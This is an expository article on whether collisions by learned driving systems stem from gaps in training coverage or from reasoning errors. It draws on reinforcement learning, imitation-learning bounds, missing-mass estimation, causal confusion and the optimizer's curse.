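# Coverage gaps and reasoning errors as causes of collisions in learned driving systems

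## Learned driving decisions and two proposed causes of collisions

A self-driving vehicle turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers have traditionally split this work into stages, which *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception finds other road users in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). Prediction estimates where they will go. Planning picks a path for the ego vehicle, the one the system drives, and control steers, accelerates and brakes to follow that path. The decision system, in the middle of this chain, takes in a description of the scene and outputs a manoeuvre or a path.

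Programmers used to write a driving system's decision rules by hand, but a learned system acquires them through training. Some recent designs combine perception and decision-making in a single "end-to-end" network. Vehicles with learned systems still collide in rare situations, and researchers often name two causes. Either the system never learned about the situation, or it drew the wrong conclusion from what it had learned and perceived. The cause affects the likely remedy, which is collecting more data in the first case and improving the inference in the second.

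### How a driving system learns to decide

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SARAD*, use a compact example: a simulated car on a four-lane highway with nine other vehicles. The state, which is everything the car observes at one moment, consists of 40 numbers, namely the position and velocity of all ten vehicles along and across the road. The car has five possible actions: accelerate, decelerate, change lane to the left, change lane to the right, or hold its speed. After each action the simulator moves the traffic forward and returns a reward, whose basic form is

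reward = 0.4 × (speed − minimum speed) / (maximum speed − minimum speed) − (1 if the car has collided, otherwise 0)

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy (the rule that maps states to actions) with the highest total discounted reward. The algorithm in this example, a deep Q-network, estimates the value of each action in each state as the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the best action in the next state. In the standard version, the car gathers experience of crashes by trying many random actions early in training. If a kind of situation never comes up in those trials, the network's estimates for it depend on generalizing from other situations.

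Imitation learning needs no reward. The network learns from recordings of human or expert driving to output what the driver did. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, appears in early systems such as ALVINN and ChauffeurNet. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists these systems among the predecessors of today's designs. The best-known weakness of behaviour cloning is drift. A small error takes the car slightly off the recorded path, into a state that the recordings do not contain. The next output is a little worse, and the errors compound (Pal, 2026, *Patronus*).

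A large language model (LLM) already has a good deal of knowledge from text, and the two main ways to make it drive are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting gives the model instructions without changing its weights. Wu and colleagues tell the model that it is an outstanding driver who makes one decision per second, describe the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars in words and numbers, and accept a single digit from 0 to 4 as the action. The prompt can also include similar past episodes from a database. Fine-tuning trains the model further on driving data, which changes its weights.

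Vision-language-action models extend this to camera images. Hu and colleagues write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the inputs (images, instructions, the vehicle's own speed), F is a vision-language model, and H is an "action head" that converts the output of F into waypoints, control commands or text. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA with ten billion parameters, outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a reasoning trace, which is text that explains the intended action. Some designs let such a model drive alone, while others use it for slow deliberation and leave the path to a faster planner.

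Researchers test these systems in two ways. In an open-loop test, they feed the system recorded scenes and compare its planned path with a reference, and the system's outputs don't affect later scenes. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the car, so an early mistake alters every later scene. *BLUE* (2026) points out that open-loop tests hide errors that would compound on the road. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, has 220 routes in 44 scenario categories. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) uses both kinds of test, with 913 closed-loop scenes and an open-loop set of 4,000 ordinary samples, 512 high-risk samples and 290 "out-of-distribution" samples.

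That last label refers to distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system encounters in use and in training. Much of the shift that matters for safety comes from the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together not negligible. Pal gives three examples of these situations, called edge cases: a double-parked delivery truck that blocks the only open lane, a pedestrian who starts to cross far from any junction, and a worker who waves traffic through a red light.

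### The claim and two definitions

Wu and colleagues add a separate safety layer that checks each proposed action and can replace it. They justify it by saying that strategies from LLMs or DRL may still fail to prevent collisions in edge cases, and they attribute these failures to "incomplete knowledge coverage or reasoning deficiencies in decision-making systems". They make this claim in their introduction without a citation or data, and they never test it. Their experiments measure how long the car drives and how much reward it collects, but they do not sort the collisions by cause.

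The hypothesis is still plausible, and Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) support one half of it in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They argue that the main bottleneck is shifting from perception and control to reasoning, though they add that perception and control are not fully solved. In one of their examples, a ball rolls into the street, and a system that reasons well would infer that a child may follow and slow down. But either cause could explain a car's failure to slow down. Its training may not have linked balls to children, or it may have learned the link but not used it in the decision.

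Telling these apart takes a definition that says what would have to change for the collision not to happen:

- **Coverage gap:** more examples or facts of that kind, with the learning method unchanged, would have prevented the collision.
- **Reasoning error:** the information needed was available to the system, and a correct inference from it would have prevented the collision.

"Available" is ambiguous here because information can be in the camera image, the prompt, a database that the system can query, or the trained weights. An investigator can read a prompt, but establishing what the weights contain is much harder.

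Both definitions can also apply to the same crash. Suppose a policy needs 500 examples of some hazard before it brakes reliably, and its training data held 50. Another 450 examples would have prevented the collision, so there was a coverage gap. But a better method of inference might have learned to brake reliably from the 50, in which case there was also a reasoning error. How much data is enough therefore depends on the learning method. Wu and colleagues, for example, credit LLMs with improving the sample efficiency of DRL, which means that it learns as much from fewer trials. Showing that a repair to either the data or the inference prevents the collision therefore does not rule out a fault in the other.

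A failure reported in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) shows that the two causes can be hard to tell apart. The model generates vehicle motion one token at a time, much as a language model generates words. In under 0.5% of cases, in scenes that should have been easy, it kept repeating its previous action and could hit an obstacle or the edge of the road. This looks like a reasoning error in a familiar setting. The paper suggests gradual drift away from the training data as a possible cause, which would make the failure at least partly a coverage gap, but it does not establish the cause.

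### A worker waves traffic through a red light

Pal's third example could end in a collision. The light is red, a road worker waves the car on, and the car drives into the junction and hits a vehicle crossing on green.

The car needed a fact about the law. The Delaware Code's *Traffic Signs, Signals and Markings* requires drivers to obey a signal unless an authorised person directs them otherwise, and the Delaware Code's *Obedience to and Effect of Traffic Laws* counts an "authorized flagperson" as such a person. The wave therefore permits the car to go, but the second provision still requires due regard for the safety of everyone on the road, so the driver must look first.

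There is good reason to suspect a coverage gap. Tandon and colleagues observe that police officers, work-zone workers and traffic guards can take precedence over signals, and that driving data represents rare scenarios poorly. This scene is rare partly because road authorities discourage it. The University of Delaware advises road crews that contradicting a live signal is "a very poor practice" because it goes against what drivers expect, and cites the state's instruction to set the signal to flash instead. To test for a coverage gap as defined here, one would add a few hundred recordings of drivers edging forward and checking for cross traffic before they follow the wave, then train again by the same method. If the new policy also edges forward and checks, and this prevents the crash, the lack of such recordings was a cause.

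The reasoning test applies if the system had detected the worker, the red light and the crossing vehicle, and its prompt stated the whole rule, including the duty of care. The correct conclusion was to wait for the crossing vehicle and then go. If the system instead treated the wave as proof that the road was clear, it made a reasoning error. Both tests could be positive for this crash, because the system would have learned to check the road from the extra recordings, but would also have checked without them if it had reasoned correctly from the rule.

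The needed fact also varies from place to place. Under the Washington State Department of Transportation's *WSR 25-20-055* (2025), a flagger's directions at a junction must not conflict with the signal except in an emergency, and the crew must otherwise shut the signal down or set it to flash red. The rule binds flaggers rather than drivers, but it means that a wave against a steady red light in Washington probably indicates an emergency, a mistake or somebody without authority. A system that knew only Delaware practice could misjudge the scene even if its reasoning were flawless, and the cause would be purely a coverage gap.

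Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo's recall of November 2026 covered problems at junctions where officers or city workers direct traffic by hand. Hogan also asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

### Rival causes

In the worker's case, the failure may come before any decision. Bossen (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, found that vision-language models classified traffic gestures with F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.39, against 0.70 for an expert baseline. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.) A system that does not recognise a wave cannot use what it has learned about flaggers. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows video models also overlooking obvious hazards and reporting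 road users that are not there. Perception networks can have coverage gaps too, and in an end-to-end model perception is hard to separate from decision-making. Simulator studies can rule out perception errors as a rival explanation by giving the decision system exact positions and speeds, as both Wu and Pal do.

Slow computation is another possible cause. Pal ran Alpamayo 1.5 on a single consumer graphics card and measured between 8.4 and 24 seconds per call, with a median of about 11. The path the model returns covers only 6.4 seconds. Pal's simulated car cruises at 8.3 metres per second, so it travels about 90 metres during a median call. Pal has a fast conventional planner drive in the meantime. Without one, the car could crash before the model returned a correct path.

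The reward may also be at fault. Under the highway formula above, a car stuck permanently at the midpoint of its speed range earns 0.2 per step, or about 2 in discounted total, while a car at top speed earns about 4. Because the collision penalty is only 1, an overtaking manoeuvre that frees the car at once raises the expected total even at a crash risk of roughly 40%. A policy that takes this gamble has made no error of inference, because the reward favours it. A poor measure of success can also hide the opposite failure, driving too slowly. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), prompted language models often matched or beat DRL on success rate by slowing down or idling, which exploited a limitation of the simulator. Their prompt had asked for high speed whenever that was safe.

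Steering, throttle and brakes each have a maximum, as Hu and colleagues note in their description of control outputs. Once a pedestrian steps out inside the stopping distance, even the best decision may come too late. The question is then whether an earlier decision, such as a lower approach speed, would have helped.

Other road users also cause collisions, and fault can be shared. In one incident from Tandon and colleagues' collection, a human driver struck a pedestrian, and an autonomous vehicle then dragged the pedestrian. A coverage gap or a reasoning error in the vehicle might explain the dragging, but neither explains the first impact.

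### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments that add or remove training data test the definition of a coverage gap directly, but even when more data prevents a collision, better inference might have prevented it too. Changing the scenario while keeping the policy fixed shows where a system fails, but it shows why only if the experimenter knows how close each scenario is to the training data. Very large amounts of simulated practice show how many collisions remain when experience is plentiful, at least for situations the simulator can produce. Questioning a language model can establish that a fact was available to it, but not that it used the fact while driving. Measurements inside the network can sometimes locate the point where information was present but stopped affecting the decision. Road records describe real harm, but researchers can seldom rerun a crash with one thing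 changed. Trials of remedies do allow reruns, but they may not identify the cause, because a safety layer that brakes in time prevents a collision whatever its cause. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that no driving benchmark jointly evaluates reasoning quality, spatial grounding, how faithfully the path follows the reasoning, and closed-loop safety.

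## Theory: why rare events leave gaps in what a system learns

A training set can miss a kind of situation or contain too few examples of it for the system to learn its effect. A network that copies a human driver can also steer itself into situations the driver never encountered. Statistics and learning theory quantify each of these causes of coverage gaps under assumptions, some of which fit driving better than others.

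### Kinds of situation that never appear

Suppose a training set contains N independent scenes from ordinary driving, and a type of situation has probability p of occurring in each scene. The probability that none of the scenes contains it is (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−pN) when p is small. A type of situation that occurs on average once in a million scenes therefore has about a 37% chance, or exp(−1), of being absent from a million-scene data set.

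The long tail holds many such kinds. To find the share of driving that belongs to kinds the data never included, multiply each kind's probability by its chance of absence and add up the results:

expected unseen share = sum over all kinds of p × exp(−pN)

As an example, let common situations make up 97% of scenes, and let three groups of rare kinds make up 1% each.

| Rare kinds | Probability of each, per scene | Unseen share after 100,000 scenes | Unseen share after 1 million scenes |
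|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.37% | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.90% | 0.37% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.99% | 0.90% |
| All 111,000 | | 2.26% | 1.27% |

Ten times as much data cuts the unseen share by less than half. After a million scenes, about 94,000 of the 111,000 rare kinds are still missing, and the car meets one of them about once in every 79 scenes, a share of 1.27%. Ten million scenes would reduce the share to 0.37%, but only because the example contains nothing rarer than one in ten million. If it also included a million kinds that each occur once in 100 million scenes, the share after ten million scenes would still be 1.27%.

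The same arithmetic limits testing. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles. A billion test miles then reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles. The same test reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

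Koopman suggested, with a question mark, that real driving has such a heavy tail. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later gave some evidence for this, finding that a shifted power law describes the variability of both human-driven and automated vehicles, especially in the tail. Power laws fall off slowly, so very rare behaviours together keep a noticeable probability. The finding describes how vehicles move, though, and doesn't show how many kinds of situation they encounter. If hazards also have a heavy tail, finding enough of them before deployment may be economically infeasible, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out.

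In practice nobody knows the individual probabilities, so nobody can evaluate the sum directly. The Good-Turing estimate gets around this. It comes from work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), and it needs only a count:

estimated unseen share = (number of kinds that appear exactly once) / N

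Hsu (2025) gives a justification in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*. If one scene is removed from the data, its kind is missing from the remaining scenes only if it appeared exactly once in the full set. The fraction of scenes for which this happens therefore estimates the chance that the next scene will be of a new kind. In the example, a million scenes would contain about 12,700 rare kinds that appear exactly once, which gives the correct answer of 1.27%.

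*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case expected squared error between 0.608/N and 0.617/N. For a million scenes, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.08 percentage points. This guarantee covers only absolute error. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator is reliably accurate in relative terms, however large the sample, unless the distribution is restricted. Driving data also break the independence assumption. If a truck blocks a lane for 500 consecutive video frames, counting frames gives 500 examples of a situation the car met once. Fewer kinds of situation then appear exactly once, so the estimate is too low. Counting encounters instead of frames would reduce this error.

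Deciding what counts as a kind is harder. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied this with motion sensors worn on the body. When they classified their recordings by activity alone, one data set had 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share of probability in poorly supported states rose with each refinement, although the recordings stayed the same. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The unseen share for driving would likewise depend on whether "delivery truck blocks the lane" counts as one kind or fifty, with separate kinds for rain, darkness and oncoming traffic.

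The threshold in that study also matters, because a coverage gap includes kinds of scene with too few examples as well as kinds with none. In the driving example, after a million scenes, 1.27% of scenes belong to kinds with no examples and 2.03% to kinds with fewer than five. If a policy needed 500 examples of a hazard before it braked reliably, practically the whole 3% would fall short, because even the most frequent of the rare kinds would have only about ten examples each and would need about 50 million scenes to reach 500.

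### The curse of rarity

Rare events can have little effect on training even when they appear in the data. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They attribute it to the rarity of safety-critical events in an environment with a very large number of variables, and consider the exact shape of the distribution's tail inessential.

Their argument concerns the way neural networks learn. Training changes the network's weights in small steps, and each step follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest. When the objective is expected reward, this is the policy gradient. Computing it exactly would require every possible scene, so the training algorithm averages the contributions of n sampled scenes. Let Y be the contribution of one scene to the gradient for one weight, and let μ be its expected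 value. Liu and Feng divide scenes into critical and normal ones, with ρ as the critical share, and make two assumptions:

1. The contributions of normal scenes average out to zero.
2. The squared contributions are as large, on average, in normal scenes as in critical ones.

Normal scenes then push the weight up and down at random without moving it anywhere useful. Compare the usual estimate with one that sets the contribution of every normal scene to zero. Both have the expected value μ, by the first assumption, but their variances per scene differ:

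all scenes: E[Y²] − μ²

critical scenes only: ρ × E[Y²] − μ²

Since ρ is less than 1, the second expression is at most ρ × (E[Y²] − μ²). The variance of the usual estimate is therefore at least 1/ρ times that of the filtered one. If one scene in a million is critical, as in an example from Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, the factor is at least a million.

As a rough calculation, suppose critical scenes' contributions to the gradient vary by as much as their average size, and the training algorithm must estimate the gradient to within 10%. Suppose also that one scene in a million is critical. The algorithm would need about 200 trillion scenes if it used them all. If it ignored the normal ones, it would still have to go through about 200 million scenes to find 200 critical ones. If it could draw critical scenes directly, about 100 would be enough. Discarding normal scenes therefore removes most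 of the noise, but collecting enough critical ones still takes many scenes unless something supplies them more often.

This is why it helps to train more densely on critical events. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes dense reinforcement learning, in which each simulated episode starts in a critical state. The algorithm then deletes the uncritical states from the recorded sequence, joins the critical ones, and passes the reward for a crash back along this shortened chain. If only 12 steps of a 1,000-step drive were critical, the signal from the crash would travel back through 12 steps.

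Researchers at the University of Michigan used this approach to train background traffic for testing automated vehicles. Mcity, the university's vehicle research centre, explains that the test car is real and the vehicles around it are virtual, trained to create challenging situations that rarely arise on the road. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that this makes testing thousands of times faster. The speed-up applies to finding failures, so a driving policy wouldn't necessarily learn to avoid them thousands of times faster. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the driving policy itself, training it against an adversary that can make only a limited number of disturbances and learns to make them at safety-critical moments.

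Liu and Feng warn in their preprint that selecting only crashes as the critical events may not be enough, because the gradient also depends on near-misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of a crash recording may also be uninformative, since nothing critical happens until another vehicle makes its dangerous move.

Both assumptions in the derivation are idealisations, as Liu and Feng acknowledge. The first fits training hostile background traffic better than training a driver, because a driver also has to learn lane-keeping and smooth braking from uneventful scenes. The second is most plausible at the start of training, when the weights are random. Once a network drives well in normal scenes, the contributions from those scenes should shrink, and so should the factor of 1/ρ. The factor of a million is therefore best read as applying to the safety part of the objective early in training.

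A similar dilution occurs in imitation learning. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, observe that minimising the average error can leave a network with large errors on rare events. If a kind of scene makes up one in 10,000 examples and the network's error on it is 100 times the usual size, that scene accounts for only about 1% of the average error. They instead update the network only on the examples with the largest errors in each batch. This can give a rare kind of scene more influence, but only if the data include examples of it.

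The curse of rarity makes it harder to diagnose a collision from a training log. Even if the log contains 200 recordings of the hazard, the system could still have a coverage gap, because those recordings may have barely affected the weights. The problem also worsens as a car improves, because a safer policy produces fewer critical events to learn from.

### Rare accidents in reinforcement learning

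In reinforcement learning, the size of the penalty for an accident creates a further difficulty. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives the example of a car learning to overtake. The return, the total reward for one driving sequence, is between −1 and 1 without an accident and −r with one. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected return by p × r.

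When the accident probability p times the collision penalty r is tiny, the learner can gain more by overtaking aggressively than it loses through the extra accidents. To hold the accident probability down to p, the designer must make r much larger than 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give one in a billion as an example of a suitably small p, so the penalty must be far more than a billion, on a scale where a perfect overtaking manoeuvre earns 1. The highway formula of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, sets the collision penalty at only 1.

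A huge penalty makes the return extremely variable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

variance of the return ≥ p × r² − (p × r + 1 − p)²

which is roughly p × r² when r is much larger than 1/p. Take p as one in a billion and r as 10 billion. Accidents then lower the expected return by 10, but the variance is about 100 billion, so the return has a standard deviation of roughly 316,000. Estimating the average return to within 1 would take about 100 billion sequences. The learner would also drive a billion sequences, on average, before its first accident.

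Policy-gradient methods commonly reduce variance by subtracting a baseline, a reference value for the expected return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem here, because the same rare, enormous penalties make the baseline itself hard to estimate. Variance also grows with the number of decisions in a sequence. In their merging scenario, the car covers 400 metres at 16 metres per second and makes ten decisions per second, or about 250 in total. They conclude that safety should depend on hard constraints outside the learned part of the system.

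The argument assumes that the learner relies on the reward for whole sequences and samples them at their natural frequency. Penalties for near-misses would give the learner earlier feedback, and a simulator can start an episode a second before a likely crash. Very large-scale self-play can also generate more sequences than could be collected on a road. The billion-sequence figure therefore does not apply to every form of reinforcement learning.

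Early in training, a car that picks random actions crashes constantly, but mostly as a bad driver would, such as by running into the car ahead. These crashes don't solve the shortage, because the hazards that remain for a good driver often come at the end of a long sequence of sensible actions. The highway simulator has five actions, so a car choosing at random reaches a state that requires ten particular choices in a row in about one of every 9.8 million attempts. If another driver must also do something that happens one time in a thousand, the chance falls to about one in 9.8 billion.

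Limited storage makes dangerous experience even rarer in the training data. A deep Q-network usually trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that deletes the oldest when it is full. In a buffer of a million steps, a state that arises once per million steps appears once on average and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. As the policy improves, records of uneventful driving replace those of earlier crashes.

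In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) encountered these problems while estimating how often a trained policy fails. They note that rare events may be "drowned out" in the stored data, and that neural networks are sensitive to imbalanced data and prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training. In one test, an agent trained by deep Q-learning crossed a small grid with a moving patch of lava and failed about 4 times in 1,000. Ordinary sampling needed 19,306 episodes on average to give a stable estimate of the failure rate, while a method that learned to move the lava in ways that made the agent fail needed 552. The policy was fixed throughout, so the experiment measures how many episodes it takes to find rare failures, not how many it takes to learn to avoid them.

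The network extrapolates its value estimates for states that the car has seldom or never visited. Errors in these estimates can spread to earlier states, because the training rule builds each estimate on the next state's estimate, multiplied by 0.9. If the network overrates a dangerous state by 1, its estimate for the state three steps earlier can be too high by as much as 0.73. Normally the car would try the overrated action and crash, and training would then correct the estimate. When the danger depends on a rare move by someone else, the car can visit the state many times without crashing, which leaves the error uncorrected.

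### Compounding errors in imitation

A system that copies a driver needs no crashes to learn from, but its small errors can compound, as described above. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Suppose the learned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, measured on the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step,

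cost of the learned policy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

One factor of T arises because each step is a new chance to make a mistake, and the other because a single mistake can spoil all the steps that follow.

In the merging manoeuvre, with T = 250 and ε = 0.001, T² × ε is 62.5, but if the error rate stayed at ε throughout, the system would make an average of only T × ε = 0.25 mistakes. In an extreme case where every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is about 29. Doubling the length of the manoeuvre doubles T × ε to 0.5 and quadruples T² × ε to 250.

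Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, attacks the problem by collecting data where the learned policy actually goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it. An initial policy learns from expert recordings. It then drives, the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and a new policy trains on all the data gathered so far. After enough rounds, some policy in the sequence satisfies

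cost of the learned policy ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive. With u = 5 and the same T and ε, the middle term is 1.25 instead of 62.5. The comparison flatters DAgger a little, because its ε refers to the states that the learned policies visit, and a network may find that wider range of states harder to fit.

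Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A policy trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and contained few examples of recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15. Examples from the edge of the track closed the coverage gap, so the total amount of data can be the wrong measure for this kind of problem.

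How far this carries over to collisions depends on u. A car that drifts 20 centimetres within its lane can recover in a second or two, but if a car accelerates towards a pedestrian at close range, even an expert may be unable to avoid the impact. In that case u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee becomes quadratic in T again.

These are all worst-case bounds, and an actual policy may do far better. The quadratic bound is tight because some problems do produce quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this growth, even if it can query the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss has a bound that grows only linearly with T under three assumptions: the same network parameters serve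 every time step, the network can represent the expert's policy, and the expert always acts the same way in the same state. A drive ten times as long would then need about ten times as many recordings to keep the bound the same, instead of a hundred times as many.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that with the total reward held to a fixed scale, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the tasks grew longer. Modern driving networks share parameters across time steps, so the old quadratic bound is probably too pessimistic for many of them. The other conditions are less certain to hold. A network cannot represent a driver who reacted to something outside the cameras' view, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that human drivers, even the same driver on different occasions, do not always make the same choice.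 Foster and colleagues find that when experts vary in this way, the gap can again grow quadratically with task length unless further conditions hold.

### Unseen situations that a policy handles well

This mathematics does not prove that a car will drive badly in a situation missing from its training data, because the policy may generalise. A car trained on double-parked trucks may pass a double-parked ice-cream van without difficulty, even if the van counts as an unseen kind of obstacle.

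Pal and colleagues keep the two matters apart in a simple identity. If B is the share of scenes with too little support in the data, then

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported scenes + B × accuracy on unsupported scenes

Suppose 1.27% of driving remains unseen after a million scenes, and the policy acts correctly in 99.9% of the other scenes. If it does equally well on unseen kinds of scene, they account for about 1% of its failures. If its accuracy on them is 99%, they account for about 11%, and if it is 50%, about 87%. The coverage calculation is the same in all three cases, so only tests on held-out situations or measured scaling curves can show which case is closest to a real system.

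Human drivers show that it is possible to generalise well from limited driving experience. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. At one scene per second, that is at most 360,000 scenes, which would leave about 1.7% of driving unseen in the example above. However, learner drivers already have years of experience of how people and objects behave, and training on text may partly serve the same purpose for a language model.

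A collision in an unseen kind of situation can therefore still involve a reasoning error if the system could have inferred the right action from what it had learned.

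## Theory: how a decision can be wrong in a familiar situation

A policy can train on thousands of recordings of pedestrians crossing and still learn the wrong rule for when to brake. A planner with a fairly accurate model of traffic can pick the one manoeuvre that the model misjudges. Counting training scenes would not reveal either fault.

### Learning from the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks reproduce the recorded actions well, but the one that receives the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.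 When it controls the car, it doesn't start braking, because the light stays off until it brakes.

In this error, called causal confusion, a policy treats something that merely accompanies the driver's action as its cause. More recordings of the same kind don't remove it. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, a typical stop lasts five seconds, and the light is off only in the first frame of braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" then gets 49 of every 50 braking frames right, and ten times as many recordings wouldn't change that proportion. To follow the correct rule, the network must find a pedestrian among many thousands of pixels and judge the distance. Human drivers also differ in how early they brake, so the correct rule may well fit the recordings less closely than the wrong one.

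De Haan and colleagues explain the problem with a distinction from the theory of causation. Behaviour cloning learns how the driver acts when a certain observation occurs on its own. To stay reliable once it takes over, a policy needs to learn how the driver would act if somebody set that observation by hand. If an experimenter switched on the light on an empty road, the driver would carry on. This would expose the wrong rule at once, but ordinary recordings never contain such a scene.

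To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for several simulated control tasks and video games. Policies without this input approached the expert's reward as the number of recordings grew, while those with it needed many more recordings to do so or never did. In the game Pong, the policy with the added input had lower error on held-out recordings but played worse. The paper also reprints results for a car in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though results varied widely between runs.

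De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then look for the subset that contains only true causes. They search either by asking the expert what to do in the states where the subsets disagree most, or by letting the different versions act and comparing their total rewards. Both methods identified the correct inputs in two simple control tasks. Letting the versions act took tens of episodes. Querying the expert gave higher rewards than DAgger with far fewer questions, but failed on the video games. They did not test the remedy on driving, where letting a wrong version drive would require a simulator.

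Under the definitions used here, the dashboard case is a reasoning error because the pedestrian was in the image and a correct inference would have stopped the car. One could also call it a coverage gap, since the data lack scenes with the light on and the road empty, but collecting more pedestrian crossings in response to the crash would not fill that gap.

### Copying the previous action

A closely related shortcut is to repeat the driver's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a policy that does this and gets all but one action in a recording right. But it never switches to the throttle, so the car never drives off. The paper proposes that the shortcut arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the network can easily recover the previous action from its inputs. Driving meets both conditions.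 Removing past actions from the inputs may not be enough to prevent the shortcut, because networks commonly learn to recover them from successive images, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021).

The habit that keeps a stopped car from driving off is a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous when the car is moving and a pedestrian steps out, because the correct action then differs from every action in the past few seconds. A driver who holds a steady speed for 30 seconds and then brakes for three changes action only once in 330 frames, so missing that change barely raises the policy's average error.

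Current systems still have this weakness. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) traces it to designs that feed the car's own speed and motion straight into the planning module, which can then rely on those inputs instead of interpreting the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can score competitively on a test with only the car's own state and the navigation instruction as inputs. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model responds to other road users.

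ChauffeurNet tries to fix this by randomly dropping the car's past motion during training (*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, 2025). De Haan and colleagues found that this kind of dropout helped in their two control tasks, but much less than their own method. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, apart from the resource-intensive general remedy of querying an expert during driving. It also describes a robot controller in which copying an input is the exact solution to part of the training problem, so no amount of data could prevent the copying.

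Researchers disagree about the cause of these failures. The same paper cites earlier work that attributes them to distribution shift rather than causal confusion. On that view, the policy's actions affect its later inputs and carry it away from the training data. The failures are then an example of the compounding errors of imitation learning, and training on recordings from the states the policy reaches should fix them.

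### How searching magnifies a model's errors

Some systems use a world model, a learned simulator, to predict what would follow from each of many candidate manoeuvres, and the planner chooses the one with the highest predicted value. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen manoeuvre tends to be too high, because manoeuvres with overestimated values are more likely to be chosen. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

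*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the standard calculation for ten equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.54s on average. With three options, the excess is 0.85s. Errors that all the options share have no effect on the choice.

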